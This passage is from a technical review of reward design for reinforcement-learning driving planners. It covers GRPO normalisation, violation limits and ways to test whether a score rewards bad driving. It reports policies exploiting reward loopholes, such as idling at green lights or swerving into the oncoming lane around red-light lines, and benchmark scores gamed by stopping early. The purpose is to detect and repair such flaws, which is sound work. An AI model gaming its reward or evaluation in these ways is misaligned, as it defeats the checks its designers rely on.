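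The test used NAVSIM-v2's hard split, which has 450 real scenes and 5,462 synthetic ones that start from slightly wrong positions or headings. In the table, "summed" means GRPO added the weighted terms and then normalised the total within each group of paths, while "separate" means it normalised each term first and then added them. The fixed weights were 0.8 for the drivable area, 0.1 for collisions, 0.05 for direction and 0.05 for everything else.

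| Training | No collision | Drivable area | Direction | Progress | EPDMS, real | EPDMS, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.978 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, EPDMS as reward | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.947 | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| GRPO, equal weights, summed | 0.891 | 0.625 | 0.876 | 0.968 | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| GRPO, fixed weights, summed | 0.887 | 0.643 | 0.887 | 0.967 | 0.463 | 0.350 |
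| GRPO, fixed weights, separate | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.971 | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, limits, summed | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.987 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| GRPO, limits, separate | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.989 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO, EPDMS as reward | 0.944 | 0.731 | 0.945 | 0.862 | 0.589 | 0.415 |
| PPO-Lagrangian (limits) | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.994 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

With equal weights, the planner made more progress by driving worse in every other respect shown. Progress rose from 0.836 to 0.968, while the share of scenes in which it left the road rose from 21 to 37.5 percent and collisions more than doubled. Its average distance from the human driver's path grew from 2.5 to 9.1 metres, which suggests it was driving much faster than the human drivers had. Yet progress made up only about 8 percent of the total weight, because it is five sixteenths of a term weighted at one quarter.

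Increasing the weight on the drivable area hardly helped. With a weight of 0.8, the summed version still left the road in 36 percent of scenes. The limits worked better, though meeting them reduced the planner's progress somewhat.

On real scenes, most of the improvement over EPDMS as a reward came from the limits, which raised the score from 0.612 to 0.743 with summed rewards. Separate normalisation added another 0.031. On synthetic scenes, the limits added 0.055 and separate normalisation added a further 0.080. Girgis and colleagues don't report how much these results varied between training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

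PPO-Lagrangian applies the same limits with PPO. It had at-fault collisions in 1.4 percent of real scenes, against 4.3 percent for the best GRPO version, and scored higher on synthetic scenes. But on real scenes it made less progress and left the road more often. It also needs a critic, which here was a second 3-billion-parameter model. A designer who cares most about collisions would have reason to prefer PPO-Lagrangian, despite its lower EPDMS on real scenes.

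### Why summing first distorts the weights

Suppose the drivable area has a weight of 0.8 and progress a weight of 0.2. GRPO samples four paths in each of two scenes, and in both the paths make 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 of the attainable progress. All four stay on the road in the first scene, but the fastest path leaves it in the second. The table gives each path's advantage.

| Progress | Scene 1, summed | Scene 1, separate | Scene 2, summed | Scene 2, separate |
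|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1.34 | −0.27 | +0.52 | +0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.45 | −0.09 | +0.58 | +0.37 |
| 0.8 | +0.45 | +0.09 | +0.64 | +0.55 |
| 0.9 | +1.34 | +0.27 | −1.73 | −1.12 |

In the first scene the paths differ only in progress, so dividing the summed reward by its standard deviation cancels the weight of 0.2, and a weight of 0.01 would give the same advantages. Summing before normalising encourages the fastest path in the first scene almost as strongly as it discourages leaving the road in the second. Normalising separately discourages leaving the road about four times as strongly as it encourages speed.

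Girgis and colleagues derive the general rule that summing the terms first multiplies each weight by that term's standard deviation within the group and divides it by the standard deviation of the total. In this example, the effective weight on progress is 1 in the first scene and 0.07 in the second.

Scenes like the first are common. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80 percent of groups contained no safety violation after a planner had learned to imitate people. In such groups, a multiplier on violations has no effect. This would explain why, when Girgis and colleagues used limits with summed rewards, drivable-area compliance stayed below 0.99 during training while progress kept rising, even though the drivable-area weight climbed almost to 1. With separate normalisation, compliance improved within about 1,000 training steps. At around step 2,500, collisions became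 more common and the weight shifted to them.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) had already proposed rescaling each reward by its variance, to stop GRPO from improving one objective at the expense of the rest. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example from language models, with two attempts and two pass-or-fail rewards. If the first attempt earns neither reward, GRPO gives each attempt the same advantage whether the second earns one reward or both.

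If four paths differ in progress by only a few centimetres, separate normalisation pushes towards speed as strongly as if they differed by ten metres. Tang and colleagues avoid this distortion by subtracting each group's mean and dividing by a constant shared by all groups. With a constant of 0.3, the fastest path in the first scene would get +0.10 and the off-road path in the second −1.90.

### Why gates worked for CaRL

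Girgis and colleagues conclude that gates are a poor training reward because a single violation removes all information about the rest of the path. But Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL successfully by ending the drive at a collision and multiplying the reward for progress by penalty factors. Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement.

Despite their similarities, CaRL's reward and EPDMS penalise failures differently. If CaRL crashes after 500 metres, it keeps the points it earned on the way but loses 1 point plus whatever it could have earned later. Under EPDMS, a car that clips the kerb at the end of a four-second path scores zero for the whole path, the same as one that drives straight off the road. Jaeger and colleagues warn that penalty factors for limits an untrained policy cannot help violating, such as those on comfort, must stay above zero, or the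 policy receives no reward to learn from.

CaRL also learned from far more driving. Its 300 million steps in CARLA amount to about 8,300 hours, compared with about 390 hours for two passes through 11,000 scenes with 16 four-second paths each. More driving gives a policy more chances to find a manoeuvre that passes every gate.

CaRL learned from scratch, while the NAVSIM planner started as an imitator and was penalised for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Its sampled paths were therefore probably similar, and similar paths tend to pass or fail a gate together. Fine-tuning can still work with a gated reward. Tang and colleagues used one at each step and improved their planner's safety on nuPlan. In *HAD*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) used gated PDMS as the reward. Their planner scored 87.3 out of 100 on EPDMS without reinforcement learning, 87.8 with the gated reward, and 88.6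 when they normalised each term separately.

The starting planner's skill may matter more than whether it has been trained before. In *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures* (2026), ordinary GRPO with a gated score reached a PDMS of 89.0, and only 2.73 percent of training samples were total failures. If most groups contain at least one path that passes the gates, scoring the others zero provides useful information.

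*NoRD* (Rawal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the case against gates. It started from the same 3-billion-parameter model and used PDMS as the main reward. Its main change was to leave out the division by the standard deviation. It also set different limits on how far an update could raise or lower an action's probability, and used no penalty for moving away from the starting planner, so the division may not account for the whole difference. All figures are out of 100.

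| Training | No collision | Drivable area | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 96.5 | 86.4 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 91.9 | 90.1 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| GRPO without the division | 97.6 | 94.9 | 79.3 | 85.6 |

Ordinary GRPO changed this planner much as it changed the one trained on EPDMS. Progress rose, drivable-area compliance improved and collisions became more common. Even with the gates still in place, the version without the division made collisions rarer than before and kept almost all of the extra progress.

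Rawal and colleagues attribute the failure to scenes where some paths succeed and others fail. Rewards vary most in these scenes, so dividing by the standard deviation reduces their influence, even though the planner has the most to learn from them. Leaving out the division may not help on every task. Liu and colleagues found that it did not improve training on a language task.

The PPO results support Girgis and colleagues. PPO doesn't normalise within groups of paths from one scene, yet it still did worse than imitation alone when EPDMS was the reward, and setting limits on violation rates raised its score from 0.589 to 0.737. These results don't show whether the gate or the small amount of training data caused the poor performance with EPDMS, since a critic may need many more examples to predict a score that often drops to zero.

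These studies are good evidence for limits but weaker evidence against gates. A more direct test would repeat Girgis and colleagues' experiment with EPDMS as the reward and without dividing by the standard deviation. Designers still use gates. *DriveZero* (2026) trains a driving policy with PPO on a product of six driving-quality scores and ends the rollout at serious violations. Liu and colleagues also found that giving a difficult goal a larger weight often failed to make a language model prioritise it. They had more success with a form of gate, withholding the reward for the easier goal until the model met the difficult one.

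### What a 1 percent limit permits

The limits apply to the scenes used in training, and the planner can exceed them elsewhere. The table shows how often the best GRPO version committed each violation in the test.

| Violation | Limit in training | Real test scenes | Synthetic test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | 1% | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| Leaving the drivable area | 1% | 7.2% | 17.0% |
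| Driving in the wrong direction | 1% | 1.1% | 10.3% |

The test scenes are deliberately difficult, so these results are not estimates of everyday driving. But a designer who needs a limit to hold in new situations has to measure the violation rate in such situations, and 450 scenes is a small sample for that. A planner with a true collision rate of 1 percent could easily have from one to nine collisions in a test of that size.

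Even if the planner met the limit everywhere, a collision in 1 percent of four-second paths would mean one every 400 seconds. At 10 metres per second, that is one every 4 km, about 200,000 times as often as American drivers have police-reported crashes. Matching those drivers would require a limit of about one collision in 20 million paths. Constrained GRPO sampled only about 350,000 paths in all of its training, too few to measure such a rate. Under that limit, the multiplier would also need about 20,000 collision-free batches to return to its previous value after one collision in a batch of 1,000 paths.

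A policy trained under a limit may commit violations up to that limit. In a small grid-world test, Girgis and colleagues allowed an agent to step on lava or let its battery run low at a rate of 1 percent. With separate normalisation, the violation rates rose towards the limit as the multipliers adjusted, and the agent became better at reaching its goal. This behaviour is intended and is reasonable for harsh braking, but most designers would want a policy to keep reducing collisions even after it meets the limit. They could keep a fixed collision penalty alongside the adjustable one, so that the total penalty never falls to zero.

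Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can meet it and still be very dangerous in rare situations. If a pedestrian crosses in 2 percent of scenes, a policy that hits half of those pedestrians and nothing else meets a 1 percent collision limit. The designer can set a separate limit for pedestrians, but training then needs enough pedestrian scenes to measure their collision rate. Some methods use a network to set a different multiplier for each situation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* warns that such a network can wrongly penalise safe states close to dangerous ones, and that it makes oscillation worse.

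When the planner cannot meet a limit, the multiplier for that limit keeps rising. If all the weights must add up to 1, it eventually leaves almost no weight for the others. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that progress on the other limits could then stall. In a separate test on mathematics problems, they required 75 percent correct answers from their smallest language model and 95 percent from the largest. They suggest tightening limits gradually during training but have not tried it.

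Finally, training enforces only the violation test, including any gaps in it. The collision limit counts only at-fault collisions, so a planner can meet it while braking in ways that cause other cars to hit it from behind. Each path either passes or fails, so touching a parked car at walking pace counts as much toward the limit as hitting a cyclist at 50 km/h. The designer can set stricter limits for more serious crashes, but those crashes are the rarest, so training has the fewest examples for estimating their rates.

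## How a score comes to reward the wrong driving, and how to test for it

The known loopholes in driving scores mostly come from ordinary design choices, such as giving points for every second a car drives at the right speed. Researchers usually find these loopholes by watching recordings, because a car that exploits one loses no points for it.

### Waiting at green lights

The Roach reward sets the recommended speed at a red light to zero, so a stationary car earns the maximum reward for speed. Jaeger and colleagues found that policies trained with this reward sometimes also waited at green lights. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that waits through a green light soon earns the maximum again.

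The loophole exists because the total reward has no upper limit. Suppose a score gives 1 point for each second at the recommended speed, which is zero at a red light, and the drive ends on arrival. A car that covers a 1 km route at 10 metres per second collects 100 points. If a light on the route is red for 30 seconds in every 40, a car that stays stopped there for ten minutes, even when the light is green, collects 450 points.

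Many training runs eventually dropped the habit, but the final policies still approached green lights more slowly than usual, presumably to catch the next red. The CaRL reward removes the incentive by giving points only for progress along the route, up to a total of 100. To check another reward for the same flaw, a designer can calculate how many points a car would collect if it stopped where it earns the most and never moved again.

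### Red lights and stop signs in the Tartu study

Sisask and colleagues tested their self-play policies from Tartu in CARLA. Their Transformer policy scored 29 out of 100 on the routes of CARLA's first leaderboard, where Gigaflow scored 93. Its most frequent infraction was running red lights, so they watched recordings of 110 red-light violations.

In 18 of them, about 16 percent, the car had driven round the light. The Tartu simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and subtracts up to 1 point from a car that crosses it. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so a car can avoid the penalty by swinging into that lane. Another term penalises driving against the lane direction, but it is too weak to prevent this manoeuvre. At the settings used for testing, it subtracts about 0.025 points per 0.1-second step, so a car that spends two seconds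 in the oncoming lane loses about 0.5 points, half the maximum penalty for crossing the line. During training, the term was at least ten times weaker for half of the simulated drivers.

Sisask and colleagues propose, but have not tested, an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, whichever lane the car came from. They also note that Gigaflow ran very few red lights, although as far as they know its lights and penalties worked in much the same way. So a driving policy doesn't always learn to exploit a gap in a violation test.

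The other 84 percent of the cases, about 92, occurred because training and the CARLA test define a red-light violation differently. In these cases, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed to yellow and then red. In training, a car commits a violation only if it touches the line while the light is red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. The test therefore penalized the policy for driving that was allowed in training, multiplying its score by 0.7 each time. Scoring the same recordings under both definitions would separate these cases from the loophole without retraining.

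The stop-sign violations had a third cause, a missing term. The Tartu map stores stop signs and yield signs as one kind of line. Yield signs are much more common there, so Sisask and colleagues treated every line as a yield sign and subtracted nothing for driving over it. They watched 117 of the resulting violations in CARLA:

| What the car did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Drove on when there was no other vehicle it had to deal with | 62% |
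| Stopped to let another vehicle pass, but before or after the sign | 24% |
| Failed to stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

In most of these cases, the policy broke the law without endangering anyone, because it had already learned from the collision penalty to watch for other cars, but not who should go first. In 63 staged encounters in Tartu, one car approached on the main road and another from a side road with a stop line. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of the encounters. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop line from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter.

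Such a convention works when copies of the same policy drive both cars, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

The policy also had no specific reward for yielding at crosswalks. In 64 scenes where a pedestrian was walking across one, the car stopped in 14 percent, passed behind the pedestrian in 71 percent and passed in front in 15 percent. A designer could add a penalty for passing a waiting pedestrian, but Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to test whether a car yielded at a stop line.

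### When giving up scores higher

Benchmarks can have loopholes too. Under CARLA's older driving score, a planner could score higher by stopping early. The score was proportional to the share of the route completed, and it halved with every pedestrian the planner hit. Suppose a planner hits one pedestrian every 2 km on a 10 km route. It scores 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.10 if it stops after 4 km, but only 0.5⁵ = 0.03 if it finishes.

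Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out the best place to stop. Let I be the factor by which a planner's infractions multiply its score in an average kilometre, and L the route length in kilometres. A planner that completes a share x of the route can then expect to score about

x × I^(xL)

which is highest at x = −1 / (L ln I). Their planner, TransFuser++, had an I of 0.43. With L at 10.3 km, it would do best to stop after 11.5 percent of the route, or about 1.2 km. At this length, stopping early raises the expected score of any planner with an I below 0.907. For a planner whose only fault is hitting other vehicles, at a factor of 0.60, that means more than about one collision every 5 km.

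Zimmerlin and colleagues programmed the planner to stop a little after this point. Its driving score on CARLA's long validation routes rose from 0.96 to 5.10 out of 100, while the share of the route it completed fell from 69 to 11 percent. None of the good entries on the public ranking had completed more than 18.1 percent, and they infer that all of these entries stopped early, whether deliberately or not. A planner that got stuck would also complete little of the route, but the CARLA team gave deliberate early stopping as its reason for changing the formula.

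The current formula adds up weighted infractions instead of multiplying factors. CARLA sets the coefficients at 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a static object, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. The planner in the example now scores 0.4 / 3 = 0.13 if it stops after 4 km, having hit two pedestrians, and 1 / 6 = 0.17 if it finishes, having hit five. It no longer gains by stopping early, but the drive with more collisions gets the higher score. That may suit a contest meant to encourage complete drives, but anyone who uses the score to judge safety also needs the number of collisions per kilometre.

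Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different fix, multiplying the share of the route completed by I itself. The score then grows in proportion to distance, from 0.28 at 4 km to 0.71 at the end in the same example. Because 0.71 is high for a car that hits five pedestrians, they also made the penalty factors harsher, reducing the one for hitting a pedestrian from 0.5 to 0.1. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) used this normalised score for CARLA's validation routes, which average 12.4 km.

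### Gains that depend on the controller

NAVSIM's simulated controller smooths out changes in a plan that are too sudden for it to follow, and the score, PDMS, depends only on the resulting motion. A rough plan can therefore score as well as a smooth one. After reinforcement learning on PDMS, the average peak acceleration in the smaller ReCogDrive planner's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but the peak in the simulated car's motion rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Zhu and colleagues also smoothed the plans of another planner, DiffusionDrive v2, which removed at least 70 percent of the jitter in its headings but changed its average PDMS by less than 0.01.

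The next test was whether gains from training persist when the car carries out its plans differently. In a simulator called WorldEngine, the planner makes a new plan every half second for four seconds. In one version, a controller drives the car. In the other, called playback, the simulator places the car exactly where the plan puts it. The table gives the average PDMS over 288 difficult scenes, before and after optimisation. Four of the planners were optimised by reinforcement learning, while TOAD searches for high-scoring paths as it drives.

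| Planner | Controller, before | Controller, after | Playback, before | Playback, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 0.580 | 0.798 | 0.688 | 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 0.628 | 0.786 | 0.690 | 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 | 0.834 | 0.787 | 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 | 0.648 | 0.516 | 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 | 0.916 | 0.761 | 0.854 |

All five planners improved with the controller, but three got worse with playback. Training reduced Qwen-Drive's road departures from 66 to 27 with the controller but raised them from 26 to 111 with playback.

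Qwen-Drive's successive plans suggest how this happened. In an earlier playback test, 83 percent of the trained planner's plans slowed the car between half a second and one second ahead, but a new plan replaced each one before then. In 196 of 287 scenes, every new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had set for the same moment. The car therefore kept postponing its planned braking.

The reversal means that these planners' gains depend partly on how the simulator carries out their plans. It doesn't mean that they would drive worse on a road, because playback is less realistic than a controller. No real car ends up exactly where its plan puts it. A designer who expects to use different control software should repeat the comparison with that software. Zhu and colleagues could not determine which part of the smoothing made the difference.

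### Agreement with closed-loop driving

In a comparison of eight planners, PDMS ranked them in nearly the same order as longer, interactive drives did. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used published results for planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes where traffic reacts. The rank correlation between PDMS and Bench2Drive's driving score was 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. An older measure, distance from the human driver's path, had a correlation of −0.36 with the driving score across seven planners. A negative correlation is expected, since a smaller distance should go with a higher score, but this one is too weak to distinguish from chance.

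Among the components of PDMS, progress had the strongest correlation with the driving score, at 0.83, and the collision term had the weakest, at 0.45. With only eight planners, a single planner can change these correlations a great deal. Without the planner called SafeDrive, the correlation for collisions would be about 0.67.

SafeDrive had the best collision result on NAVSIM and ranked third on PDMS, but came fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues say it was overcautious and was penalized for driving slowly. This is doubtful, because the version of Bench2Drive they used reports slow driving separately and does not deduct for it in the driving score. By their own figures, SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM (84.3 percent) than VADv2 (82.3) and Hydra-NeXt (81.8), two of the planners that ranked below it on PDMS but above it on Bench2Drive.

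The Tartu study has clearer examples of excessive caution. The policies got stuck in 17 percent of their CARLA drives. In some drives, the car stopped halfway round a tight turn that it had room to complete. In others, it pulled out to pass another car, met an oncoming vehicle, and stayed there because neither would move. Scoring by collisions alone would favour such a car, so a benchmark also has to report how often cars get stuck.

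The correlation of 0.90 supports using PDMS to roughly rank planners with different designs. A designer who trains on the score needs to know whether a gain in PDMS makes one particular planner better, and the correlation is weaker evidence for that. The comparison by Zhu and colleagues tests this more directly, and three of its five planners failed when the controller changed.

### Agreement with human judgement

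If EPDMS matched expert judgement, the trained drivers who recorded NAVSIM's data should score almost perfectly. *DriveCritic* (2025) reports that they do on collisions, drivable area, direction, traffic lights and time to collision, but that they lose points on progress and lane keeping. In many of the low-scoring scenes, the driver had moved sideways within the lane or slowed down for a good reason. The reference planner used to calculate the progress term does not account for these reasons.

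Human paths also reveal the opposite weakness. *StyleDrive* (2025) points out that any path that goes further than the reference planner's gets full marks for progress, even if its pace is nothing like a person's. Its own method instead compares the distance travelled with the human driver's and penalises paths that go too far or not far enough. This would expose a planner that rushes, but could also penalise one that sensibly waits where the recorded driver did not.

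A more direct test is to show people two paths and ask which is better. *DriveJudge* (2026) uses 862 pairs from *DriveCritic*'s collection and counts how often a score gives the preferred path the higher number. GPT-4, a language model, chose the preferred paths, and people checked its choices. With this many pairs, the measured agreement is accurate to about 3 percentage points. However, the results do not describe driving in general, because the collection concentrates on disputes over lane keeping and progress, and *DriveJudge* removed the pairs without a clear preference.

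Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) bases its score directly on human judgement. Raters graded possible paths in unusual scenes, and a planner scores well if its path is close to one they preferred. The grades cover aspects of driving that nobody has written a rule for, but people must grade paths for every new scene.

The people who label driving data can also make mistakes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (Asodia, Dagda and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that puts safety ahead of speed when it detects a risk to a pedestrian. Asodia and colleagues compared the detector's warnings with one person's labels on 1,315 samples of real driving. The two differed moderately, and the detector flagged some unsafe moments that the person had missed. Because only one person labeled the samples, the study could not measure how often people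 disagree with one another. A designer should have several people rate each scene, because a score can hardly be expected to agree with raters more often than they agree among themselves.

### Testing a score before relying on it

In the easiest test, which needs no trained policy, the designer writes pairs of paths in which one is obviously better, then checks which scores higher. Knox and colleagues ran a small version of this test when they compared a completed, a crashed and a parked drive. Zhu and colleagues made 42 pairs by shifting paths sideways into an oncoming lane without changing their speed. The shifted paths ran against the traffic for an average of 8.8 metres, yet the average difference in PDMS was 0.00002.

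The table applies the test to PDMS. All the paths are smooth, and except where stated they stay on the road and avoid near-misses.

| Better path | Worse path | PDMS, better | PDMS, worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its lane, 0.9 progress | Drives in the oncoming lane, 0.9 progress | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| Waits before changing lanes, 0.9 progress | Cuts in, and a faster car hits it from behind, full progress | 0.958 | 1 |
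| Stops for a school bus, no progress | Drives past the bus, full progress | 0.583 | 1 |
| Touches a parked car at walking pace | Hits a parked car at 50 km/h | 0 | 0 |
| Narrowly misses a cyclist, full progress | Hits the cyclist | 0.583 | 0 |

The score ranks only the last pair correctly. A tie should count as a failure, because a policy in training then gets no extra reward for choosing the better path. Ties are common in practice. In 274 of 450 difficult NAVSIM scenes, several of DiffusionDrive v2's candidate paths tied for the highest PDMS, although some had more jitter than others.

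Hand-made pairs cover only the mistakes the designer has thought of. To find others, the designer can train a small policy on the score, or search for paths that maximise it, and then watch the highest-scoring rollouts. If a loophole appears in 1 percent of rollouts, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. The designer can save time by sorting the highest-scoring rollouts by another measure, such as distance driven in an oncoming lane, and watching the worst first.

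That other measure has to be independent of the training score. Tartu's own simulator did not record a red-light violation when a car drove around the red line. Sisask and colleagues found the behaviour because CARLA tests for red-light violations differently. The independent measure must have different gaps from the training score, but it doesn't have to be better.

A test should also report each type of violation separately, before and after training. On NAVSIM's second version, reinforcement learning made the smaller ReCogDrive planner leave the road less often and make more progress. But its score for consistency between successive plans fell from 0.764 to 0.329 on the real scenes. Its total EPDMS changed from 0.278 to 0.270, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Separate figures also show when a planner makes more progress but leaves the road more often, as happened under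 EPDMS-like rewards with equal weights.

Even a separate figure for progress can mislead, because PDMS counts progress as zero whenever a path fails a gate. If a planner passes the gates in 70 percent of scenes and makes 0.8 of the attainable progress in those, its reported average is 0.56. If its pass rate rises to 81 percent, the average rises to 0.65, although the car drives no faster. NoRD's pass rate rose by about this much, and its reported progress went up while its plans became slower and shorter. Reporting progress only for paths that pass avoids this problem.

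The designer should also report the quantity underlying each pass-or-fail term. On nuPlan, reinforcement learning increased the peak jerk of a planner called Plan-R1, but the planner's comfort pass rate in replayed traffic did not measurably change.

A policy can also score well by memorising the test. *PlanT 2.0* scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive, a record for learned planners when it appeared. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved a construction site from the planner's lane to the opposite one, the planner still swerved as if its lane were blocked. When they removed the traffic cones and left the warning sign, it ignored the obstacle. CARLA's construction sites all look alike, so the benchmark had never penalised this memorisation. Making small changes to familiar scenes is an easy way to find such shortcuts.

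After repairing a score, the designer has to repeat the tests. One repair worked as intended. TOAD's average compliance with driving direction fell when it searched for paths using PDMS, but rose slightly when it used a score that includes direction.

### Anchoring the policy to human driving

A designer can also keep the score unchanged and train the policy to stay close to human behaviour. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried this with a deliberately simple reward: plus 1 for reaching the goal and minus 1 for a collision or leaving the road. Discounting makes an early arrival worth more than a late one, so the policy learned to rush.

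They first trained a second network, the anchor, to imitate a small amount of human driving. They then trained the policy by self-play with a penalty for differing from the anchor:

penalty = λ × Σ h(a) ln(h(a) / π(a))

Here h(a) is the probability that the anchor takes action a, π(a) is the policy's probability of taking it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the anchor brakes with probability 0.8 and otherwise continues. A policy that brakes with probability 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.03λ, while one that brakes with probability 0.1 gets 1.36λ. The policy can still depart from human habits where that earns enough reward.

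The table shows the results in 10,000 test scenes where the other road users replayed human recordings.

| | No human data | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Reached the goal without either | 96.7% | 96.8% | 97.3% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to training cut the policy's at-fault collisions by two thirds but more than doubled its road departures, so the share of faultless drives hardly changed. Even with 30 hours of data, the policy left the road in 1.1 percent of scenes.

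The remaining collisions were milder. The impact changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour in 23.3 percent of collisions without an anchor and in 2.0 percent with one, though the second figure is imprecise because it amounts to about one collision. The anchored policy also rushed less, taking 6.4 seconds on average to finish a drive, compared with 3.8 seconds without the anchor.

For comparison, a model trained mainly by imitation on 52 days of driving had at-fault collisions in 1.6 percent of scenes, although its movements resembled human driving more closely. Resembling human driving and avoiding collisions are separate goals, so a designer has to measure both. The anchored policies still had at-fault collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 percent of the 200 hardest scenes.

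*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger anchor, trained on the full Waymo dataset, and also rewarded the policy for actions to which the anchor assigned a high probability. The policy scored 0.741 for realism on a 0-to-1 scale, against 0.710 for ordinary self-play. With the anchor in place, removing the reward for reaching the goal did not make the policy perform worse, and it also removed the incentive to rush.

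Anchoring might close the Tartu loophole, since people rarely use the oncoming lane to get past a red light, but neither experiment tested this. Sisask and colleagues suggest using human data for rules such as yielding, for which they cannot write a reliable penalty. The policy would then also learn common human faults, such as rolling through stop signs, unless the score penalises them.

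## Why rare hazards are neglected and what can be done

A policy can't learn from human driving data how to handle a hazard that the recorded drivers never met. A score can miss such a hazard because the simulated scenes never contain it, because it appears too rarely to affect the average, or because no term in the score accounts for it.

To find out why a hazard is neglected, a designer can first write two paths, one that handles it well and one that handles it badly, and score both. If the scores are equal, the score lacks a term for the hazard, and more scenes won't help. If they differ, the designer can then count the scenes that contain the hazard and calculate how far the average falls when the policy fails in all of them. Suppose the hazard appears in one scene per 1,000 and failing lowers that scene's score from 0.95 to 0. The average then falls by less than 0.001. Under PDMS, a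 policy could make up for that by raising its progress elsewhere by a quarter of a percentage point.

### Hazards that never appear in the scenes

NAVSIM's standard training set has about 103,000 scenes of four seconds, or 114 hours of driving. At 40 km/h, that is about 4,600 km. If drivers meet a hazard once in 100,000 km, the chance that the set contains even one example is roughly 1 in 20. All 1,282 hours of nuPlan's recordings cover about 51,000 km at the same speed, and there would still be a 3 in 5 chance that they contain no example.

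These estimates of the number of hazards are rough and could be too high or too low, because NAVSIM's scenes were not sampled at random. The filter that discards scenes in which the human driver scored low may also have removed some in which the driver had to leave the road to avoid something.

Testing has the same problem. Suppose a policy has no collisions in n independent rollouts. The highest collision rate p still compatible with that result, at 95 percent confidence, satisfies

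(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 rollouts without a collision, the true collision rate could still be 0.3 percent. With four-second rollouts at 40 km/h, that is one collision every 15 km. American drivers have one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. To show with the same confidence that a policy crashes no more often than they do, a tester would need about 2.5 million km without a crash, or 56 million such rollouts. A single crash would raise the requirement to 3.9 million km.

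The bound also applies only to the kind of driving tested. A policy can complete millions of clean rollouts in one kind of traffic and still crash often in another.

### Traffic the policy has never met

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained driving policies in PufferDrive by self-play for 100 billion agent steps, about 2.8 million hours of simulated driving. They then counted at-fault collisions in 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings. The collision rate was close to zero when self-play policies also drove the other cars, but about ten times higher when the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The higher rate did not fall steadily with more training. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, widened the gap between the two rates.

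The Intelligent Driver Model is not an aggressive opponent, so a likely explanation is that the self-play policy had learned to rely on other cars moving as it would, much as the Tartu policies developed their own convention for who goes first. The policy had the most at-fault collisions with replayed human drivers, who don't react.

The benchmark score is zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort and lane position. The table gives average scores out of 100 on the busy scenes and on 1,000 scenes drawn at random. The hybrid uses the rule-based planner PDM unless all 15 of PDM's candidate paths score zero, in which case it uses the self-play policy.

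| Planner | Busy scenes, self-play traffic | Busy scenes, formula traffic | Random scenes, self-play traffic | Random scenes, formula traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM | 29.1 | 24.0 | 66.8 | 63.7 |
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| Hybrid | 59.4 | 48.5 | 71.2 | 65.8 |

In the busy scenes, the self-play policy lost 13 points when the traffic changed, and PDM lost 5. Distelzweig and colleagues consider random reward weights, as used in Gigaflow, an effective remedy, but one that needs far more training. A less demanding precaution is to reserve at least one traffic model for testing. The benchmark has no traffic lights or stop signs, so it can't be used to measure how a change of traffic affects red-light and stop-sign violations.

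### Building the hazard into the scene

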